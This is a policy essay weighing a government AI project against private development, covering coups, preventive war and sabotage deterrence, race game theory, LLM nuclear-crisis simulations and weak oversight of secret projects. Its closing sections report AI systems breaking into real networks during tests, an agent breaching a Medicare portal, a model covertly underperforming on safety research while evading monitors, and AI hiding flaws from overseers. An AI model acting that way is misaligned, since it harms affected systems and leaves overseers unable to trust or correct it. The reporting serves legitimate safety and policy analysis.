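Having several AI suppliers would make some coups much harder. Davidson suggests that two companies could audit each other's models for hidden loyalties, and that a military robot might run on OpenAI's system while Anthropic's could shut the robot down. A chief executive who had corrupted one system would have no reason to expect help from the other. With a single national project, every military system might share the same flaw, and nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to find it.

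Having several competing suppliers offers less protection against a president who openly demands loyalty, because he can put the same demand in every contract. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Companies would be a stronger check if most of them refused together.

Legislators, judges and officials could also act early, as South Korea's legislators did. An army would need time to buy a large robot force, and the purchase would go through budgets and procurement offices where people could ask whom the robots obey. But Venezuela's legislators, judges and officials had years of warning and failed to stop Chávez. Davidson also worries that the danger might appear and its outcome be decided within a single four-year term, before voters could respond.

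Powerful people also have selfish reasons to resist a leader's takeover. Davidson considers China and Russia at very high risk because their leaders have already removed many of the usual checks. But Xi still relies on generals, officials and workers, and perhaps a thousand people near the top of the Communist Party would lose their influence if he no longer needed them. They could block an AI system that obeyed only him if they understood in time what it would do. This is partly why Davidson, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recommends openness about whom AI obeys.

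The same handover to AI could leave democracies safer than they are now. Officials can be frightened or bribed, but an AI workforce that reliably followed the law and reported suspicious orders would be harder to intimidate. Davidson thinks such systems could make a coup almost impossible unless most citizens wanted one. He took seriously Filan's point that people have sometimes improved their governments by breaking the law, as the American colonists did when they left the British Empire. Citizens of a democracy could still change the law that the AI enforced, but in a dictatorship, AI that never broke the law would enforce whatever the dictator had written.

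## Would state development make war more likely?

A leader with superintelligence could threaten other countries as well as his own citizens, so rival governments would have reason to act before he had it. The most direct route to war is a preventive attack, in which one country damages another's AI project because it fears what the finished system could do.

### The security dilemma

Governments that want only to be safe can still frighten each other into a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. When one state builds up its defences, others feel less secure, and their response alarms the first state. Robert Jervis set out this logic in a 1978 article and treated uncertainty as central to it. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new weapon is for defence or attack will assume the worst, and may choose to fight now rather than face a stronger enemy later.

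In RAND's collection of papers on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the security dilemma worse. Progress in AI is harder for spies to measure than a missile stockpile because it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. The same model may also be useful for both defense and attack. One that finds software flaws, for example, can help protect a country's power grid or shut down another country's.

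Who runs the project affects how threatening it looks to rivals. A company with millions of customers has an obvious commercial reason to build better models. A rival would find it harder to think of a harmless reason for a secret military programme, even if it were training the same system.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the two assumptions behind the usual case for an American race to superintelligence also count against racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. If both are true, the United States has a strong reason to finish before China, but China has an equally strong reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival and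 to consider attacking the data centres and chip factories behind it.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war:

1. China might not realise how important superintelligence is. In that case, the United States would not need to race.
2. The United States might keep its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
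3. China might expect to win, and so have no need to attack. This requires a very close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

China also has more reason to use force if its spies cannot steal the project's work. If they can, the United States gains no lasting lead.

Even if the United States avoided war, it would face two other dangers. Superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage only if AI improved very quickly, because rivals could keep up with slower progress. Such rapid improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of something that could defeat every army would be catastrophic. If the government did keep control, the few people directing the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China.

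Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions only for the sake of argument. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, doubts the first. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once to escape retaliation, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The enemy could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, even though its economy is tiny compared with America's.

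Fearon's argument is a good reason to doubt that a preventive war would be worth fighting, but a government could still start one. Karl Mueller observes in the same collection that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### When would a rival strike first?

Let p be a rival's estimate of the chance that the leading project will bring a decisive advantage, L the loss the rival would then suffer, and C the loss it would suffer in the war that an attack would cause. If an attack would certainly stop the project, the rival gains from striking early when C is less than p × L.

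Suppose L is 100 and C is 20, in any units. The rival then gains from an attack if it thinks the chance of a decisive advantage is above 20%. The estimates below are illustrative.

| What the rival sees | Estimated chance (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies selling AI products | 10% | 10 | No |
| An open state project that aims for military superiority | 30% | 30 | Yes |
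| Nothing, because a state project is still secret | 5% | 5 | No |
| Signs of a secret project, but not its progress | 32.5% | 32.5 | Yes |
| A state project that inspectors have found to be harmless | 5% | 5 | No |

In the fourth row, the rival thinks the secret project is equally likely to be ordinary research, with a 5% chance of producing a decisive advantage, or an advanced effort, with a 60% chance. The rival's overall estimate is therefore 32.5%. Secrecy protects a project only while almost nothing leaks, and a partial leak can be more dangerous than openness. Inspections would help if the project were ordinary research, because the rival's estimate would fall to 5%, but if inspectors found the advanced effort, the estimate would rise to 60%.

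Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack, each of which changes a different part of this calculation. A government can protect its data centres, which makes an attack less likely to work. If an attack on the open state project had only a 50% chance of stopping it, the expected benefit would fall from 30 to 15, which is less than the cost of war. The government can also threaten retaliation, which raises C. Or it can reassure the rival, for example by promising to share the technology. If the rival believed the promise and its expected loss fell from 100 to 50, the expected benefit of attacking the open project would also fall to 15.

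Between nuclear powers, C could be far higher than 20. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after China had tested its first bombs, but did not. These cases suggest that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres. Katzke and Futerman worry that a government might think it could keep a limited attack from growing into a nuclear war.

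Mueller adds that China may not want to attack. It could instead let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use.

### Threatening sabotage

Sabotage costs much less than war, so governments might use it against projects that would never justify a missile strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this system, any state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeded.

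They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies find out what a rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its training data, weights or chips.
3. Hackers openly attack its cooling systems or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy its data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the lower steps would usually be enough. They also argue that this situation already exists, because states cannot reliably protect large AI projects. No current defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. This is partly why they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI. Satellites would easily spot a huge compound in the desert, and China would not wait for the project to succeed.

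To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and avoid attacking sites that only run ordinary AI services, which inspections could identify. An AI inspector might eventually examine a project's code and report only whether the project followed the rules, which would protect its other secrets.

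The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that deterrence needs clear red lines that each side can monitor. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and governments may disagree about when it has gone too far. Security at AI projects would also have to keep out terrorists while still letting foreign governments watch and interfere. Officials might develop the means of sabotage too slowly, or be too afraid to use them.

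Mueller argues that a government has little reason to fear retaliation if it expects its sabotage to stay hidden. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see some advantage in such secrecy, since training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which makes an attack easier to hide. But a government could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

Threats of sabotage might slow a race lasting years, but they would be much less useful in an intelligence explosion lasting a few weeks, which could end before officials acted. They would also endanger private projects. If sabotage cost only 3 in the earlier example, it would be worth using even against the companies in the first row of the table.

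### Can rivals trust each other to hold back?

Deterrence is meant to make the consequences of racing too severe. If both governments would prefer that nobody raced, they might need only enough trust in each other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| The state's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
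|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. When the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is therefore better if q is more than one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if inspectors could not catch every violation.

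The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth only 2. If mutual restraint were worth 3, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth less than racing alone, the states would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Trust would then not be enough to prevent a race.

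In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out which of the two situations applies. In their model, two identical countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of finishing first is x, which is less than one half.

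If one country is careful, the other can raise its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x by accelerating. Its expected gain from doing so is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, it is stable for both to be careful, as long as each expects the other to be.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 80, or 20. If both countries think the loss from the added risk is 10, they will race, and each will end up 10 worse off than if both had been careful. If they think the loss is 30, they have reason to cooperate. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because it will lose the 30 either way.

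In a longer version of the model, the countries choose a speed and keep to it each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when careful development brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With a cost of 10 in the example above, and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, careful development needs to earn only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI rises to 50%, it needs to earn 10 more per round. An agreement that is stable today could therefore fail as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon.

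Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that the countries are equally capable, have the same information and agree about the risks. In reality, one government might think the danger is exaggerated, or expect its rival to bear more of the harm. The model also excludes attacks during the race, although c can include the danger of war between great powers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that both the costs and the rewards favour restraint. They use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a mutual race is worth 2, and racing alone is worth 4. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of dangers such as preventive war, misuse and loss of control. Each country is still tempted to race alone, because that remains worth more than mutual restraint.

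The argument therefore depends on their doubts about the prize. The most advanced AI might easily defeat a country with today's models but not one whose models were only slightly behind. Theft or sabotage could also close the gap. If such doubts lowered the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would do better by holding back too.

Leaders might race even if they take the dangers seriously. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers the two outcomes equal threats to its survival, it will build it.

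### AI in current wars

Armed forces already use much weaker AI in combat. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country in lorries. The service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. The aircraft hit included several bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that similar attacks by large numbers of autonomous drones might threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike, and that AI could help find hidden missile launchers and submarines.

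Most publicly confirmed American military uses of AI involve processing information. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, said they were using AI tools to sort through huge amounts of data in seconds. He said humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a month earlier that the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the Pentagon did not confirm this.

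American policy permits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023 and cited in OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the department, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons was therefore stricter than the government's rule.

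Limits on AI control are firmer for nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use them. But a leader who makes the final decision may still rely on an AI system's account of what the enemy is doing and which responses are available.

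### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models might behave in such a crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

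At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a player threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and attacks only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. A safety test without time pressure might therefore have made the model look much more cautious than it would be in a real crisis.

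All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, but the simulation, which randomly made some actions more severe, raised it to the maximum. Accidental escalation happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent was never told that it was unintended.

The rules probably explain some of this aggression. Players won by gaining territory, and the side that escalated further generally gained more of it. In some scenarios, players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for strong statistical conclusions and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other parts of each scenario.

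Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use in a larger and simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended attacks most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

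The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a leader who asked the same question twice might get different advice. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not say which answers were right, and multiple-choice questions cannot show how a crisis would develop as each side responded to the other.

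Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and neither tested an AI system working with human officials. They are better evidence that a model's advice can change with deadlines, wording and chance than that AI would start a nuclear war. Armies already use company-built models, so replacing a company's project with a state one would not remove the problem.

### Could state control make war less likely?

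Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close their rivals are to AGI. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race in which governments could follow one another's progress might therefore be safer than a slow, secretive one. Advanced AI could also help leaders predict how an enemy would interpret their actions.

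In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to stay ahead. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and a government racing for military superiority would have strong reasons to avoid openness, so the proposal provides little support for a secret state project.

A clear lead by one country could discourage war if others decided they could not catch up and had little to fear. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s. But the early atomic arsenal was small and the Soviet Union could expect to build its own bomb, whereas a lead in superintelligence might look permanent. If so, the most dangerous time would be just before the leader finished, when its rivals could see that it was close and still had a chance to stop it.

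Governments can make treaties with each other, which gives them an important advantage over companies. Kreps notes that companies' timelines and incentives can differ from their governments', which makes it harder for states to signal restraint. If the US government directed all frontier development in the United States, it could promise China a pause and then order one. Full state control is not essential, though, because the government could also make and keep such a promise by regulating private companies or through a joint international project.

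Researchers disagree about whether the other side could verify the promise. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that look different from most civilian AI facilities. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, are more pessimistic. They argue in the RAND collection that military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that would make military systems easier to recognise.

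A state project on a few dedicated sites might be easier to inspect than research spread across several companies' commercial data centres. But a rival could also use inspections to choose targets for an attack, and a government that had built the project for military advantage would be reluctant to let inspectors in.

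## Would a government project be better at preventing accidents and loss of control?

A single state project would have safety advantages over competing companies, but the people running it would also find it easier to ignore warnings. A government that kept foreign inspectors out of its project would have to find its own mistakes. Some would be ordinary accidents, such as a test that damages outside computers, and the worst would be losing control of a superintelligent system.

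### Room to slow down

Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of China. Its testers find that the newest model lies to them, and fixing this would take three months. If the company stops to fix it, the competitor overtakes it, perhaps with a model that has the same flaw. A government project that had absorbed both companies could make the fix and still lead China by three months. It might also start with a longer lead, since Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips would bring progress forward by about a year.

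A state project could also be more secure. Classified networks are not connected to the internet, so a model that misbehaved during a test would have fewer ways to reach outside systems. Better-protected weights would be harder for thieves to steal and run without the model's safeguards. And a president who wanted to halt a training run would not have to worry about shareholders or customers.

These advantages depend on what officials do with them. A project set up to achieve military superiority might use its lead to build a stronger model. A government can also stop development without being the developer, as the Fable order showed. When officials stop a company's model, the company bears most of the cost, but if they stopped their own project, they would give up a programme on which they had staked their careers and perhaps the country's defence.

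Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares a US National Project with three alternatives. In the project they describe, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. The table gives their risk ratings. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

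| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lead, with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| States hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher lower the risk of misuse from high to low under a government project because it could centrally impose safeguards and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They keep the risk of losing control at high because they think nobody knows how to control superintelligence and a race with other countries would replace the race between companies. They want any such project to have a plan for noticing when its approach has become too dangerous, and they consider how to design that plan an unsolved research question.

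The ratings are the judgements of two researchers who both favour a halt. A reader who thinks a few extra months of safety work could prevent an accident or loss of control would rate a national project higher than they do, but only if that reader also believed the project would take those months.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its original purpose was to beat Germany to the bomb, but work sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Its leaders scheduled the first nuclear test for mid-July, partly so that President Truman would know the result during his talks with Stalin at Potsdam. They did not warn or evacuate the people living downwind in New Mexico.

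### Who would check a secret project?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025). He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep its capabilities secret for longer, because they would fear public anger, faster rivals and a shutdown. AI would be doing much of the research, so few employees would need to know.

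In a secret project, a few dozen people would have to make the system safe and judge whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Suppose engineers proposed retraining a model so that people could follow its reasoning, which would take several months and make the model less capable. Nobody outside these two groups could argue for the delay.

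Kokotajlo thinks company leaders would bring in the president even if their motives were entirely selfish, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who had already agreed to help protect it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would probably lack the expertise to judge the safety evidence, and would hesitate to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak.

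A larger group of reviewers is more likely to catch a flaw. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance of finding it and 300 have a 95% chance. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real reviewers make some of the same mistakes. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

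Small secret groups sometimes assess dangers correctly, but they also make serious mistakes. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Nine years later, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

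The Castle Bravo error was at least obvious as soon as the bomb exploded. Kokotajlo is most worried about flaws that lead an AI system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. A project might mistake a system with such a flaw for a safe one and trust it with more and more work. He thinks this is the most likely outcome if a small group develops AGI in secret.

His argument is against secrecy, and he was mainly describing a private company with the White House as its partner. But a state can keep secrets better than a company, because it can classify the work and imprison people who leak it.

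Openness also has drawbacks. Kokotajlo once opposed it because he thought news of progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race anyway and that China would find out what was happening. Stalin's spies learned about the Manhattan Project even though its leaders hid it from most of Congress. Kokotajlo's argument is less convincing for smaller American companies, which cannot spy on a competitor as well as a foreign state can and might learn a lot from its publications. A state project that had absorbed its domestic competitors would have less reason to worry about helping them, so it could be more open than a company about its safety problems, though military officials would probably still want to classify those problems.

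### Do public bodies obey safety rules?

Outside checks matter only if a project has to respond to them. The best statistical evidence on how public bodies respond comes from American environmental law, which sets the same standards for many public and private facilities that do the same work. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared how often public and private facilities broke the rules and what happened to them afterwards.

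Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The table gives the main results, as reported in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

| Facilities | Public facilities compared with private ones |
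|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely to be out of compliance |
| Power plants and hospitals | 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation |
| Water utilities | 14% more health violations |
| Water utilities | 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation |
| Power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | 20% less likely to receive a fine |
| Power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction |
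| Water utilities that broke the rules | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations. A private firm can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager may need politicians and voters to approve higher charges. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. The public pays when a city's water utility is fined, and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to close the US Navy.

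A public body can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a court case over its Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, then got an exemption from Congress. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, which concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

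Konisky and Teodoro found more monitoring violations at public utilities than at private ones. This result is the most relevant to AI, because safety testing is a form of monitoring. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, an article about the same water law, gives a reason to expect the opposite, since a private owner may skip tests that could reveal contamination and force it to pay for repairs.

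The study followed existing facilities and did not assign owners at random. Public bodies may serve places that private firms avoid, which could explain some of the difference. Lack of money mostly doesn't apply as an explanation to a national AI project, which would have far more of it than a small town's waterworks. The difficulty of punishing public bodies applies more strongly, since any regulator would find it hard to punish a secret programme that the president considered vital to national security.

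The private facilities in the study faced regulators who could fine them, but American AI companies face mostly voluntary rules. The results therefore don't show that these companies would be safer than a state project. The study supports private development under a strong regulator, which the United States does not have for AI. Konisky warned against reading it as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability, and suggested that governments could also give public bodies better incentives and more help to comply with regulations.

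### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Alibek was not there and had heard this from colleagues.

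The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest explanation would have revealed that it had broken the treaty. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American scientists in 1988, and some of them found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

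Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes. In 1994 the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

Private laboratories have accidents too, but the state also had the power to silence doctors and maintain a false account for 13 years, during which other laboratories could learn nothing from the missing filter. An AI accident might require a much faster warning. If a model had copied itself to servers abroad, the servers' owners would need to know within hours what to look for, and to warn them, a government would have to admit that the model existed.

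The Soviet Union had no free press or independent courts, so Sverdlovsk is a better guide to a Chinese or Russian project than to an American one. But a democracy could have the same motive to lie if it had signed a treaty against superintelligence and was building it anyway.

### American nuclear-weapons plants

The United States also concealed dangerous releases. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium for bombs, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment. The aim was probably to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. People living nearby found out in 1986, when the Energy Department made old documents public.

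For much of this period, the same agency made the weapons and supervised their safety. In 1974 Congress moved regulation of civilian reactors to a separate agency, but the weapons plants stayed outside its authority. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, which ran the plant for the Energy Department, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. That year the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine the department for past violations of two pollution laws, and Congress then amended one of them. The government now estimates that cleaning up the weapons sites will cost more than $500 billion.

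This record resembles a secret American AI project more closely than anything in the environmental study does. Officials worked in secret under military pressure, with little outside supervision, and accepted risks to neighbours who could not object. The raid on Rocky Flats shows that one part of a government can police another, but it came 37 years after the plant opened. An AI system that was hiding its faults would have to be caught far sooner.

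The government's nuclear record also includes great successes. No American nuclear weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, although bombers carrying them have crashed. The US Navy has run reactors on submarines and ships for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reported reactor accident, while largely regulating itself. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, was strict about training and design. The sailors who run the reactors also live beside them, so they share the danger.

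The leaders of an AI project would share the danger too, because they could not expect to survive a loss of control any better than the public. This is a good reason to hope the project would meet the Navy's standards instead of Hanford's. However, the Navy could test prototypes on land and rely on well-understood physics. Kokotajlo points out that new rocket designs still explode, even though engineers have detailed simulations and established laws of nature to work from. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a trained system will have.

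### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The companies had serious accidents of their own. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In each, Claude models broke into real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Their testers had described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed both the error and the models, which had discounted signs that the systems were real. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did.

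Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October. An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

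OpenAI also disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks when they were described as safety research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items in those tasks, compared with 16% when matched tasks were described as research to make AI more capable. The model did not admit that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. A secret project with a small staff would probably rely on AI for most of its checking, so a fault like this could weaken the work meant to find it.

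Disclosure let other people act. Users of the software repository could look for the malicious package, other developers could check whether their own test systems were connected to the internet, and researchers could start studying why a model hides poor work. The reports also had a modest political effect. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, says that Trump's request for "tremendous self-policing" in September followed alarming accounts of AI systems escaping their makers' control.

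The companies chose what to publish and when, and the Australian case shows how late they can publish. Their lists of incidents also can't be compared with the absence of reports from a secret project, because a company that reports 19 failures may have a better safety record than a government that has had 50 and reported none.

Government bodies can be open about accidents too. MLex reports that a state testing institute, the AISI, disclosed that an agent had exceeded its authority in a research setting, and that the institute had changed its testing procedures as a result. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's institute, published work on models that cheat in its tests and on weaknesses in AI companies' internal monitors. Both institutes test other organisations' models, so they have less to lose from bad results than a state developer would.

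### The American testing centre goes quiet

The American counterpart is a small unit of the Commerce Department, which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it and the British institute published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources, names the White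 House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, questioned the decision in a letter that month and wanted the centre to resume publication. He noted that the president's new executive order had assigned tests of AI's cyber skills to a classified process.

Publication did resume, or had never completely stopped, but apparently only for foreign models. The list of publications kept by NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, includes assessments of two models from Z.ai, the second of which came out in August. It also includes a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, which found that the model trailed the leading American ones at hacking. The list contains no evaluation of a new American model after June. The centre has also issued guidance on testing and on responding to incidents, so the Associated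 Press report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

Even the evaluations of Chinese models may have become less complete. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on how these models manipulate content.

The centre has also lost independence. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent director in November. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.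 Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

The White House has been just as secretive about the testing framework it completed in August. In September it agreed to give documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, but it later refused to release key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

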